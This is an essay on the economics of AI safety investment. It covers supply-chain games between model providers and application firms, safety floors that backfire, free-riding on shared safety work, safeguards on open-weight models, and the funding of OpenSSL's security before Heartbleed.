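If one firm owns the scarce layer, that firm may collect the reward when a developer improves a model. Farrell and Katz (2000), in *Innovation, Rent Extraction, and Integration in Systems Markets*, study a monopolist whose product works only with a component that several independent firms compete to supply. In AI, the monopolist might sell chips or cloud computing, and the independent firms would be model developers.

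For example, suppose every buyer would pay 10 for a system with an ordinary model and 12 for one with a safer model, and that running a model costs nothing. Ordinary models sell for zero. The developer of the safer model can charge 2, and the monopolist gets the other 10. The developer receives the full value of the improvement, so it has the right incentive to make it. A developer can therefore earn money from safety even in a commodity market, if buyers value it and rivals can't match it.

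The monopolist also wants the 2, and Farrell and Katz describe several ways to get it. It can set its own price first, at just under 12, so the developer must charge almost nothing or lose the sale. It can build its own model, worth 11 to buyers. Nobody buys that model, but competition from it limits the developer's price to 1, and the monopolist charges 11. Or the monopolist can refuse to work with the developer's model unless the developer charges a low price or licenses the improvement to its rivals.

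Farrell and Katz call these moves squeezes. The monopolist isn't trying to drive the developer out, because good models make its own product worth more. But a developer that expects a squeeze has less reason to pay for the next improvement, which hurts the monopolist too. The monopolist would gain by promising in advance to leave the developer its reward, if it could make the promise credible. Farrell and Katz compare the monopolist to a regulator, which also has broadly good incentives and a great deal of power but has trouble committing itself.

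A squeeze can also move research from one firm to another without reducing the total. In one of Farrell and Katz's examples, two developers each try to make an improvement, and research has a middling cost. If both are independent, each chooses a one-in-three chance of success. If the monopolist owns one, that developer's chance rises to a half and the other's falls to a quarter, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 56% to 62.5%. Farrell and Katz still count this as a loss, because the monopolist is spending partly to squeeze its rival and the extra research costs more than it is worth.

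In their basic model, the monopolist's income depends on the second-best component, because that component limits the price of the best one. The monopolist therefore gains from spreading an existing improvement to the leader's rivals, and may gain nothing when the leader moves further ahead. Everyone in the model buys the best version, so spreading the improvement helps no buyer. AI is different because many AI models are in use at once. A chip maker that spread a known safety method among all developers would protect the users of the weaker models, but it might also discourage whoever was going to invent the next method.

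### Safety that only some customers want

So far, every buyer has valued an improvement equally. In a working-paper version of the article, Farrell and Katz drop that assumption, and the case for integration can then reverse. For example, a phone assistant for small businesses might have clinics as a third of its customers and hairdressers as the other two-thirds. A clinic would pay up to 2 for the assistant, and a hairdresser up to 1. Making the assistant better at recognising emergencies is worth a further 0.6 to a clinic and nothing to a hairdresser.

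A single firm that makes the whole product and charges one price will charge 1 and sell to everybody, bringing in 1 per potential customer. Charging 2 and selling only to clinics would bring in 0.67. The improvement would let it charge clinics 2.6, but that would bring in only 0.87, so it would keep the price at 1. Because the improvement would add nothing to its revenue, the firm won't make it, even if it costs very little and clinics would gain far more than that.

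Two separate firms would make the improvement. Their double markup raises the price to 2, where only clinics buy, and the improvement lets the firms charge 2.6. Only a third of potential customers pay the extra 0.6, so the improvement is profitable if it costs less than 0.2 per potential customer. (The working paper puts the limit twice as high, apparently by mistake.) The clinics get a safer assistant, but the hairdressers can no longer afford one. Farrell and Katz present this as an exception and still expect that integrating two sole suppliers would normally improve incentives.

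*Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) explains why. A price reflects what quality is worth to the buyer who is barely willing to purchase, not to everyone else. A firm that sells to the mass market therefore focuses on keeping the hairdresser who might cancel. The clinic would also prefer a safer assistant, but it would have bought one anyway, so its preference has no effect on sales.

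The firm could avoid this problem by selling two versions, a basic one at 1 and a safer one at 1.6. Clinics would be no worse off with the safer version, and the firm would earn the extra 0.2 per potential customer. But a clinic has to know it needs the safer version, and a patient who calls a clinic using the basic version isn't protected by the safer one.

### What buyers cannot see

All these models assume that buyers can see quality before they pay. Economides and Lehr state the assumption explicitly and leave externalities and imperfect information to future work. Farrell and Katz consider a case in which suppliers don't know how good their rivals' products are, but buyers still do. But a clinic can't easily tell which of two phone assistants would miss a blood clot, because few callers have one and a short trial may include none.

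A firm's profit depends on the value that buyers perceive. In the cloud example, an improvement that customers value at 2 is worth 101 to the cloud firm. If customers believe it is worth only 0.2, the gain falls to 10, and if they can't detect it, the gain is zero. Safety that buyers can't detect therefore earns the firm as little as safety that protects only outsiders. Independent tests that buyers trusted could restore some of the gain, but only for harms that buyers care about.

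When buyers can't check quality, a seller's concern for its reputation usually protects them, but a commodity price weakens that protection. Klein and Leffler (1981) argue in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that the hope of repeat business keeps a seller to its promises only if the price is far enough above cost that cheating would lose the seller more in future profit than it saves. Suppose a host earns a margin of 100 a month from a clinic and expects to keep the clinic for two years. It would lose about 2,400 if the clinic left after finding out that the host had stopped running a safety check. A host that sells at cost has no future profit to lose, so even a tiny saving makes cheating worthwhile.

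The owner of the scarce layer has future profits to lose, so concern for its reputation could still lead it to maintain quality, but only if customers would discover a fault and blame the owner for it. Neither is likely for a chip maker, since few clinics know whose chips run the AI that answers their phones. An application firm is easier to blame, but it may not earn enough to pay for research on the model.

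The cloud firm gains from a free model whether or not anyone can judge how safe the model is, so the incentive to commoditize models is more certain than the incentive to improve them. When buyers can't see quality, the problem of identical rivals gets worse, because a developer can no longer escape the commodity price by making a safer model.

The argument that the scarce layer's owner will pay for safety holds only for faults that customers notice, such as lost bookings and wrong answers that come to light. Owning every layer, from the chip to the phone assistant, would give a firm more reason to fix faults that lose it customers, but no more reason to prevent an epidemic, unless a law or contract made it pay for the harm.

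## How model providers and application firms divide safety spending

In the clinic example, the developer could train its model to recognise the signs of a blood clot, or the application firm could adapt the model and test it on recorded calls. Both would gain from a safer product that customers trusted, but each would rather the other paid for it. Two recent formal models, which economists call games, predict how much each firm spends and what happens when a rule makes one of them spend more. In both games the developer is a provider, meaning it sells access to its AI model.

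### One provider and one application firm

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) set out their game in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. It builds on *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), the same researchers' earlier account of how two firms share the work of improving a model. The firms first agree how to split the revenue. The provider then brings the model to a safety level x, and the application firm raises it to a final level s. If d is the provider's share and r is the revenue from each unit of safety, the payoffs are:

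Provider: d × r × s − c₀ × x²

Application firm: (1 − d) × r × s − c₁ × (s − x)²

The numbers c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety work is for each firm, and the squares mean that each further step costs more than the last. Revenue rises with safety, on the assumption that customers can see safety and will pay for it.

Let r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, and let the firms split revenue equally. The application firm moves last. Each unit of safety earns it 0.5, so it adds safety until any more would cost over 0.5 per unit. It therefore adds 0.25, whatever level of safety it inherits from the provider. The provider faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each firm receives 0.25, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

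A single owner of both firms would do twice as much work at each stage and reach a safety level of 1, because it would keep all the revenue from each improvement. The separate firms stop early because half the revenue from each firm's work goes to the other.

If the model is a commodity, the provider's share of revenue, d, is close to zero, so it does no safety work. The application firm keeps all the revenue and produces a safety level of 0.50 alone. That is the same level as under an equal split, but the firms' joint profit falls from 0.375 to 0.25, because each additional unit of safety costs a firm more than the last and one firm now produces them all. The safety level stays the same only because the two firms have the same costs. If the provider could do the work at half the cost, an equal split would produce a safety level of 0.75, and a commodity price would cut that to 0.50.

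### A floor that lowers safety

Suppose a regulator imposes a safety floor of 0.49 on the application firm alone, when the product already reaches 0.50. The provider now knows that the application firm must make up any shortfall below 0.49, so the provider can spend nothing, and safety falls to 0.49. The application firm spends 0.240 to comply, receives 0.245 in revenue and keeps 0.005, just enough to keep it in the market. The provider also receives 0.245 and, with no spending, earns more than the 0.1875 it had before.

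A loss of 0.01 is trivial, but a lower floor can reduce safety by more. The provider gains by doing nothing whenever half the floor is more than 0.1875, so any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to the level of the floor. A floor of 0.38 would remove almost a quarter of the product's safety. A floor below 0.375 would have no effect.

These figures assume an equal revenue split. In their proof, Laufer and colleagues instead let the firms renegotiate and choose the split that maximizes their joint profit. The provider then does nearly as much safety work as before (0.245) but takes almost 88% of the revenue, and the application firm makes no profit. The safety level is again 0.49.

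Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, whenever both firms get a share, some weak minimum safety requirement on the application firm lowers overall safety. The range of harmful requirements is wider when the provider's share is large. The danger therefore shrinks as a model becomes a commodity and the provider's share falls, because a provider that earns nothing from safety has no safety spending to withdraw.

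Simulations of 49,686 versions of a game in which the firms can improve both performance and safety also showed that a safety floor can backfire when it is just below the unregulated level. In another example, with three application firms, a floor on those firms made two of the three products less safe. In the simulations, when only the application firm faces a floor, the provider spends on performance and leaves safety to the application firm.

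### Floors on both firms

A safety floor of 0.5 for the provider and 1 for the application firm makes both better off. Each does 0.5 of the work at a cost of 0.25 and receives 0.5, for a net gain of 0.25. The product reaches the safety level that a single owner would choose.

The firms couldn't have reached this outcome with a promise alone. Once the provider had contributed its 0.5, the application firm would earn the most by adding only 0.25. It would earn 0.3125 and leave the provider with 0.125, which is less than the provider earns without an agreement. A provider that foresees this won't do the extra work unless the floors make the promise credible.

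This table gives the results for several rules, with revenue always split equally:

| Safety floor | Provider's level | Final safety | Provider earns | Application firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 on the application firm | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 on the application firm | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the provider | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
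| 0.5 on the provider, 1 on the application firm | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict floor on the application firm alone also raises safety to 1, but it leaves that firm with no profit. The provider does just enough work to keep its customer from leaving the market. A floor on the provider alone raises safety to 0.75, and the application firm gets the benefit.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that the gain from mutual commitment may help explain why some companies call for regulation. A company might also want rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, but the game has only one provider, so it can't test that explanation. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the game does not assess any existing law or show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes.

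### One provider and many application firms

In Tsoy's model, the provider sells to many application firms, which lose money when accidents happen. The provider first pays for safety training, and each firm then bargains with it over a fee. Next, each firm can pay for further training on its own data. Finally, the firms compete with one another for customers.

The provider's training improves every firm's product, while a firm's own training improves only its own. But the firm's data are closer to what its product does. Tsoy writes the safety level of a firm's product as

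s = k + n^ρ

where k is the amount of the firm's own training data and n is the amount of the provider's. The power ρ is between 0 and 1 and measures how well general training carries over to a particular product. The baseline model has n = 1. Accidents reduce a firm's profit by Ab/s^β. Here b is the cost of accidents at the baseline level of safety, A measures how strongly the firm's profit responds to its costs, and β measures how quickly training reduces accidents.

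The provider pays the whole cost of its training but bears none of the accident costs, so it gains from safety only through the fees application firms pay. When training makes the model worth more to a firm, the two split the gain through bargaining. Because the provider gets only part of the gain, it tends to stop training too early. The firms may together be willing to pay for more training, but each negotiates alone, and no firm's fee reflects what the extra training would be worth to the others.

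Tsoy finds that providers invest more in safety when they charge application firms a flat subscription than when they charge per token. A per-token fee makes each extra sale more expensive for the application firm, so it sells less, and the fee costs the firm more than it brings the provider. A flat subscription avoids this loss, but providers generally quote prices per million tokens.

### The cost of doing the same work a hundred times

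Suppose there are 100 application firms, Ab is 100, β is 1 and ρ is 0.5. A unit of training data costs 1, whoever buys it. The firms pay subscriptions, and bargaining gives the provider half of each firm's gain.

If an open-weight model has only baseline safety, each firm's accident losses and training costs add up to 100/s + (s − 1), which is lowest when s is 10. Each firm therefore spends 9 on training, and together they spend 900.

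A paid provider weighs its own costs against half the accident losses of all 100 firms. It chooses n to minimize 0.5 × 100 × 100/√n + n, which gives an n of about 184. Spending about 183 gives every firm a safety level of 13.6. No firm adds more, because each would have stopped at a safety level of 10.

Using the open-weight model thus requires almost five times as much safety spending and produces a less safe product, because 100 firms each pay for similar work. The provider still underinvests. If it could collect the firms' whole gain, it would spend about 291 and reach 17.1.

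If Ab stays at 100, the paid model is safer than the open-weight model only when it has more than 40 customers. With 40 firms or fewer, the final safety level is 10 with either model, but the paid model can still save money. With 20 firms, the provider spends 24 to bring the level to 5, and each firm spends another 5 to reach 10, for a total of 124. The same firms would spend 180 on safety with the open-weight model. With four firms or fewer, the provider does nothing beyond the baseline, so the paid model no longer reduces total spending.

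In Tsoy's appendix, a free open-weight model lowers the fees a paid provider can charge even if no firm uses it, but it does not change how much the provider invests in safety as long as firms keep buying from the provider. In the example, a firm using the free model would spend 9 on training and lose 10 to accidents, for a total of 19. With the paid model, it loses only 7.4 to accidents. The provider gets half of the 11.6 difference, or 5.8 per firm, on top of the cost of running the model. Across 100 firms, this comes to 580, more than three times the provider's outlay of 183.

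A provider can therefore make money from safety even when a rival model is free, provided that accidents cost the application firms money, the firms know the paid model is safer, and no other provider sells the same safety. Tsoy extends the game to several providers and finds that investment stays the same only if switching between them is difficult. If switching is easy, they undercut one another until none gains from serving customers. Switching is easy for many of the routine uses in which models have become commodities, so providers earn the least from safety there.

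The comparison also assumes that nobody has improved the open-weight model. If someone had paid for the same training and published the result, all 100 firms would start at 13.6 for free. The waste occurs because the firms don't share the work, and open weights don't prevent them from sharing it.

### Competition on price and on quality

Accidents raise an application firm's costs, so a safer firm can take customers from its rivals. Tsoy finds that this generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Suppose ten firms sell fairly similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's similarity scale from 0 to 1) and β is again 1. Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm aims for twice the safety level that would maximise the industry's profit. But that level is only about 3% above the best one for firms and buyers together, so the extra safety is excessive mainly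 from the point of view of the firms' owners. Neither benchmark counts the harm that accidents do to consumers.

Tsoy also finds that the best level of safety usually rises when the benchmark includes harm to consumers, but it can fall if most of the harm is impossible to prevent. Safer products are cheaper to supply, so firms sell more of them, and more people suffer the accidents that remain.

Competition also has the opposite effect, because it reduces each firm's profit and leaves it with less to protect. In Tsoy's game, the safety level that an application firm would pay for on its own falls as the number of firms grows.

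*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) separates price competition from quality competition. In its game, two application firms pay a provider to fine-tune its model (train it further) on the firms' data, and more data makes a better product. Quality means general usefulness, so the results apply to safety only where buyers notice and value it.

Suppose the provider's services are free, the model's base quality is zero and the firms' only cost is preparing data, with a cost coefficient of 1. If customers don't switch between the firms, the formulas give 0.33 units of fine-tuning data per firm. If customers switch in response to price (a setting of 1 in the game), the product's price falls by 39% and fine-tuning falls to 0.22, because each customer brings in less money and improving the product to attract them is less profitable. If customers respond to differences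 in quality as strongly as to differences in price, fine-tuning rises to 0.45.

A provider that charges for fine-tuning softens the effect of price competition by cutting its fine-tuning price to win back demand, which leads application firms to buy more. Qian and colleagues prove that stronger price competition helps buyers overall when computing and data preparation are expensive, but hurts them when both are cheap, because quality then falls too far. One passage of policy advice in the paper reverses this result. Stronger competition on quality always helps buyers, though it lowers the application firms' profits.

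A provider that already sells a commodity model at cost can't cut its price to restore fine-tuning, so the direct effect of price competition is likely to remain. Clinics can compare prices much more easily than safety, which pushes suppliers to compete on price and discourages them from improving the product. Honest information about quality would help. Qian and colleagues cite the US Federal Trade Commission's case against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" that could not do what it promised.

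### Moving liability and subsidising safety

Tsoy finds that a provider doesn't do more for safety when a regulator merely divides an existing liability between the provider and the application firms. Suppose accidents cost an application firm 10 a month, and a new rule makes the provider pay 4 of that. The provider raises its fee by 4, so the firm still pays 10 in total, and neither the safety level nor anyone's profit changes.

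This result requires that the provider and the firm can bargain over both the fee and the firm's safety work, and that both can pay what they owe. A developer that gives its weights away has no fee to raise, so it couldn't pass on the cost of liability. If the application firm is judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages it owes), moving liability to a provider that can pay makes the provider bear a cost that nobody bore before.

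Tsoy treats such additional liability separately. The liability raises safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. If training can't, the liability works like a tax on using AI, so the firms sell less and have less reason to invest.

The effect of a subsidy depends on who would otherwise pay for the next unit of safety. In the example with 100 firms, the provider does all the safety work. A subsidy that cuts its costs by 20% raises the safety level from 13.6 to 14.6, while the same subsidy to the application firms has no effect. With 20 firms, a 20% subsidy to the firms raises the level from 10 to 11.2, while a subsidy to the provider only replaces work that the firms would have done.

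### Why weak floors backfire in only one game

In Tsoy's game, a safety floor on the application firms never makes the provider spend less on safety, and it can make the provider spend more if it is above the level the firms would reach themselves. With 100 firms, a floor of 9.9 has no effect because the products already have a safety level of 13.6. A very strict floor could make AI too expensive for the application firms, which would then stop using it. A floor on the provider never lowers final safety, although the application firms may cut their own safety spending in response. If this floor is too strict, the provider may leave the market.

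The shapes of the cost curves explain part of the difference. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the application firm adds 0.25 to whatever level it inherits, so without a rule, any work the provider skips is missing from the final product. With a floor, the application firm has to make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's game, each unit of training costs the same, so an application firm aims for a fixed level, such as 10, and always makes up the shortfall, so the provider could leave the work to its customers with or without a rule.

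The order of bargaining affects how much a provider gains from investing in safety. In Tsoy's game, the firms negotiate the fee after the provider has invested, so a provider that has saved a customer five units of training can charge for part of the saving. A higher safety floor makes the provider's work more valuable, because customers would otherwise have to do more themselves. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the firms fix the revenue split before anyone does any work, so the provider gets its half even if it has done nothing.

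AI companies usually set prices once a model exists and buyers can test it, which is closer to Tsoy's order. But a small application firm pays the list price and can't bargain. Backfiring seems most likely in long partnerships that fix each side's share in advance, and least likely with free models, whose developers get no share.

### What both games leave out

Both games assume the regulator can enforce a floor perfectly. In practice, someone has to measure whether a phone assistant meets the required level, and an application firm with a profit of 0.005 would have a strong reason to cheat.

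Neither game covers catastrophes. In Laufer and colleagues' one-attribute game, a single number represents every kind of safety, and firms invest only because revenue rises with that number. If customers pay nothing extra to prevent an epidemic among strangers, revenue doesn't rise with safety (r is zero) and both firms spend nothing. A floor could still require the work, but firms would have to fund it from what customers pay for performance. If the floor applied only to the application firm, the provider would have no reason to help, even though it trains the model.

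Both games also leave out developers that release weights for strategic reasons. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study that choice in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. A developer that opens its model saves on hosting and makes the model easier for an application firm to improve, but it gives up its share of the revenue and gains only reputation in its place. Qiu and colleagues find that a developer tends to keep a strong model closed, because it can sell the model as it is, and to open a weaker one at least partly. Meta did much the same when it kept Muse Wonder closed and opened the weaker Muse Spark Open.

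In this game, managing the safety risks of an open model is part of the cost of releasing it, and that cost rises with openness. The developer does not choose a level of safety separately. But Laufer and colleagues' formulas can easily include a developer that is rewarded with reputation for releasing an open model. If each unit of safety in the final product brought the developer 0.2 in reputation, or in sales of a complement such as cloud computing, it would do 0.1 of safety work, compared with 0.25 when it shared the revenue equally.

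## Why firms free-ride on shared safety work

The games above involve one provider and its customers, but rival developers also depend on one another's safety work. A safety method that one firm publishes can help them all, and an epidemic that began with one firm's model would harm people no matter which firm built the model. Each firm would rather the others did the work, and how much the firms do depends on how their efforts combine. Economists had usually assumed that contributions to a public good add up, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that sometimes only the smallest contribution counts, or only the largest.

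### Three ways for efforts to combine

The economist Varian (2003), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied this idea to computer systems. Two firms each choose an effort x, and their combined effort F determines the probability P(F) that the system works. A firm gains v if it works and pays c for each unit of its own effort, so its expected payoff is

P(F) × v − c × x.

F can be the sum of the two efforts, the smaller of them if the least effort counts, or the larger if the greatest counts. Varian compares this to a city's defences, which may depend on the total work of the wall's builders, on the wall's lowest point or, if there are several walls, on the highest wall.

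For example, let P(F) be 1 − e^(−F), so that each unit of effort removes about 63% of the remaining risk. Each unit costs a firm 1, whether the firm is large or small. The large firm gains 8 if the system works, and the small firm gains 4.

If the system's chance of working depends on the firms' total effort, the large firm adds effort until any more would cost it more than it gains. It stops at 2.08 units, where the system works with probability 0.875. The small firm does nothing, because on its own it would have stopped at a probability of 0.75. It gains 3.5 at no cost, while the large firm gains 4.92 after subtracting the cost of its effort. A planner who counted both firms' gains would raise the probability to 0.917.

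When safety depends on the lower of the two firms' efforts, neither firm gains from working harder than the other. Any equal level of effort, from zero up to the small firm's limit, is therefore an equilibrium. The best equilibrium has an effort level of 0.75, while the planner would choose 0.833. Raising effort to the planner's level would reduce the small firm's payoff by 0.07 and increase the large firm's by 0.26, so the large firm could pay the small one to do more and still be better off.

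When only the greatest effort counts, one firm should do all the work and again reach 0.917. But the firm with less at stake may end up doing it. If the small firm has already reached 0.75, the large firm gets 6 by doing nothing and only 4.92 by working, because it can't add to the small firm's effort and would have to start from scratch. Varian states that when both firms choose at once, only the one with the higher ratio of benefit to cost works, but with these numbers either firm could be the one that works. If the firms move in turn, Varian finds that the large firm can commit to doing nothing and leave all the work to the small firm. This can also happen when efforts add up, so it is safer for the firm with less at stake to move first.

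A third firm that gains only 2 would make both problems worse. If efforts add up, the outcome stays at 0.875 while the planner's target rises to 0.929. If only the lowest effort counts, the best equilibrium falls to 0.5, and a firm that gains 1 or less would do nothing, which would bring the result to zero for everyone.

The right penalty also depends on how the firms' efforts combine. If efforts add up and the large firm must pay 4 (the small firm's loss) whenever the system fails, it will choose 0.917 on its own. If only the lowest effort counts, Varian recommends a standard of care, with liability only for a firm that falls below it.

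Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) acknowledge in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* that real people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts. Their experiments still confirmed the predicted order. People free-rode least when the smallest contribution set the level of the public good, and most when the largest contribution did.

### Which safety work fits which case

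Published research is closest to the greatest-effort case, because once everyone can use a good method, a slightly worse one adds almost nothing. This is most true of breakthroughs, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* distinguishes from marginal improvements to established training methods. Many laboratories make such improvements, and their contributions add up. The firm that gains most from research may also not be the one that can do it most cheaply. A chip maker might gain more than anyone from public trust in AI, but a developer can study its own model for less money.

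The value of pooled incident data depends roughly on how much firms contribute in total, because every report adds a case. If ten firms run phone assistants on the same model and each handles 20,000 calls a month, a fault that appears once in 100,000 calls would reach any one firm about every five months, and its staff might well dismiss it as a fluke. Together, the ten firms would see it about twice a month. A firm that reports nothing can still learn from the others' reports, unless the pool excludes it.

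Safeguards on downloadable models are closest to the least-effort case. If several models are equally capable, someone who wants help making a pathogen can pick the one with the weakest safeguards, and the other developers' care makes no difference. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests before the August 2025 release of gpt-oss-120b, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. People have also fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to disable their safeguards, according to the November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

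This match isn't exact. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that even removable safeguards can deter opportunistic users, who may not have the skill or patience to get around them. Stronger safeguards on one model may therefore do some good even if another model has weaker ones. Cornes (2007) analyses such "weaker-link" cases in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, with the strict minimum as the extreme case. The match also fails when one open model is far ahead, because its developer alone decides how well to protect the most dangerous capabilities. Moonshot, with the best open-weight model in December 2026, has more influence over this than the developers of the many similar models behind it.

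An agreement among developers to keep up their safeguards would be fragile. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) shows that when everyone's security depends on whoever makes the least effort, cooperation in a large group can collapse even if each player is only slightly likely to defect. With eight developers, each 95% likely to keep its promise, the chance that at least one breaks it is about a third.

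Grossklags and colleagues also describe a "weakest target" game, in which the attacker harms only the least protected player. Developers may see a scandal this way. The public suffers if any model helps to start an epidemic, but most of the blame may fall on that model's developer. A developer worried mainly about blame only needs to be slightly more careful than its least careful rival.

Testing and incident response each involve several kinds of work. Building a shared set of emergency calls for testing resembles published research, while running the test on one product mostly benefits that product's maker and users. Repairing an open-weight model also resembles research because one firm can make the repair for everyone, but each host then has to install it. If the repair fixes an ordinary fault, a host that doesn't install it harms only the people its own customers serve. But if the repair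 adds a safeguard against misuse, people can avoid the safeguard as long as one host still runs the old version.

### Why some firms contribute anyway

Like the large firm in the example, a firm may be large enough to gain from its own contribution even if all the others free-ride. If twelve equal firms shared the same total gain of 12, none of them would contribute, because even the first bit of effort would bring a firm no more than it cost. The planner would still want 0.917 units of effort. Competition in a commodity market makes the problem worse by leaving each seller with little to gain from contributing.

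Firms in one industry may also share a reputation. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American plant owners realised they were "hostages of each other", according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. They eventually built an unusually effective system for policing themselves, backed by the threat of stricter regulation. But when a lawsuit between Three Mile Island's owner and the plant's manufacturer began to expose bad practices, the other owners' first response was to press for a settlement, which limited the publicity without making any reactor safer.

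A firm can also learn from taking part, because a team that has worked on a safety problem can understand other people's results faster and use them in its own products. If the small firm in the example recovered half its spending this way, its net cost would fall to 0.5 per unit, and it would be as willing to do the work as the large firm. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that by mid-September OpenAI had been working on safety with its two main rivals for several weeks. Such work probably gives each company a better idea of how the others test their models.

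A firm may also pay for shared work to shape the standards. The same three companies plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Nobody has yet said how it would enforce its standards.

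李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (roughly, "Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push ahead with an AI safety body") reports that the authority's first round of evaluations will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models. Some people in the industry fear the authority will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers, who may have little say in the standards. Rules based on what the three founders already do would cost them little and their rivals more. Excluding open models would also exclude the developers whose safeguards matter most in the least-effort case. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that a larger group has proposed its own guidelines.

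### Results that firms keep to themselves

Any firm can use a published safety method, so it is hard to get somebody to pay for developing one. Test results raise a different problem, because a developer can keep them private for as long as it likes. Once it has paid for a test, publishing the result would cost almost nothing, but customers, courts or competitors might use it against the firm. More funding for testing wouldn't help outsiders if the results stayed secret.

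A rival can also learn from a warning that it is falling behind. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The news alerted defenders but also showed what Anthropic could build. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has proof of a danger and must decide whether to publish it, knowing that a rival may respond by speeding up its own research.

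Suppose 60% of laboratories with such proof are well ahead, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory issuing the warning is at least 50% likely to be one of them. If the rival speeds up, this costs an advanced laboratory 2 and any other laboratory 1. Publishing brings a benefit of 1 and costs anything from 0 to 5. Ding's formulas then imply that advanced laboratories publish 10% of their dangerous findings and the others publish 15%, while the rival speeds up after a quarter of warnings. If a subsidy doubles the benefit of publishing, the laboratories publish 20% and 30%, but the rival speeds up after half of warnings. The chance that a dangerous finding sets off a race therefore rises from 3% to 12%.

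Ding proves that if a laboratory's only reason to publish is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk even though they sometimes start a race. A subsidy can undo this result. Adding a confidential channel makes a rival less likely to speed up after each public warning.

Outside auditors could do a similar job by examining unpublished results without passing them to competitors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

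### Layers of defence

The main objection to the least-effort case is that a strong layer can make up for a weak one. The same objection applies to Economides and Lehr's worst-component assumption. Hoepman's *The Weakest Link Fallacy* compares a well-designed security system to an aeroplane that can still land after one engine fails. A burglar who breaks a weak lock still has to get past the alarm. If someone clones a payment card, the operator can spot the copy in its records and block it.

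In the worked example, a safeguard with effort x fails with probability e^(−x). If an attacker has to defeat two safeguards that fail independently, the attack succeeds with probability e^(−x₁) × e^(−x₂), or e^(−(x₁ + x₂)), which is the formula for efforts that add up. The firms therefore reach 0.875 instead of at most 0.75, but the small firm free-rides again. In the clinic's supply chain, a good filter from the application firm could give the developer less reason to improve the model.

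Hoepman's objection applies to safeguards that a misuser must defeat one after another. It doesn't hold when the misuser can choose between models, because strong safeguards on one model don't protect another.

Many safeguards also disappear when someone downloads a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) groups safeguards into five stages: choosing the training data, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring after release. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can remove the filters, and nobody else sees the logs. The choice of training data has a more lasting effect, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites evidence that filtering harmful topics out of the data prevents misuse more robustly.

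Some layers of protection are outside the AI supply chain, such as a DNA supplier that checks what its customers order. If a model's safeguards stop half of all attempts to make a pathogen and the supplier independently stops 90% of the rest, 5% get through. Every developer benefits from the supplier's check without having to pay for it.

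## How open-source software and Android phones got their security paid for

Most commercial products contain open-source software, whose code anyone can read, change and reuse. Google gives its phone operating system, Android, to phone makers in much the same way. Many firms earn money from complements to these free products, such as cloud computing, consulting and search advertising. If the theory is right, these firms will pay for security when their own customers would notice if it were missing, and will otherwise leave other firms to pay for it.

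### OpenSSL and Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a library of ready-made code that other programs use to encrypt traffic between websites and their visitors. On 7 April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL that let anyone on the internet read up to 64 kilobytes of an affected server's memory at a time. That memory could hold passwords or the keys that protected the site. Netcraft, a firm that surveys web servers, estimated that half a million trusted websites were vulnerable. The bug had been in released versions of OpenSSL for two years.

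Very little of the money those websites made had reached OpenSSL. *Economics of Free Software* (2014) quotes Steve Marquess, who handled the project's finances, as saying that the OpenSSL foundation typically received about $2,000 a year in donations and relied otherwise on consulting and support contracts. In five years, its gross revenue had never exceeded $1 million a year. In a text carried by Zeus News, Marquess wrote that OpenSSL needed at least six full-time staff, "not just one".

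ACM Queue calculated that $2,000 would buy about 20 hours a year of a good programmer's time to maintain more than half a million lines of code. The project had more than this, because consulting income also paid programmers. But clients were paying for work they needed themselves, which took time away from the shared code. Marquess praised one developer who could have earned far more from clients but refused to neglect OpenSSL.

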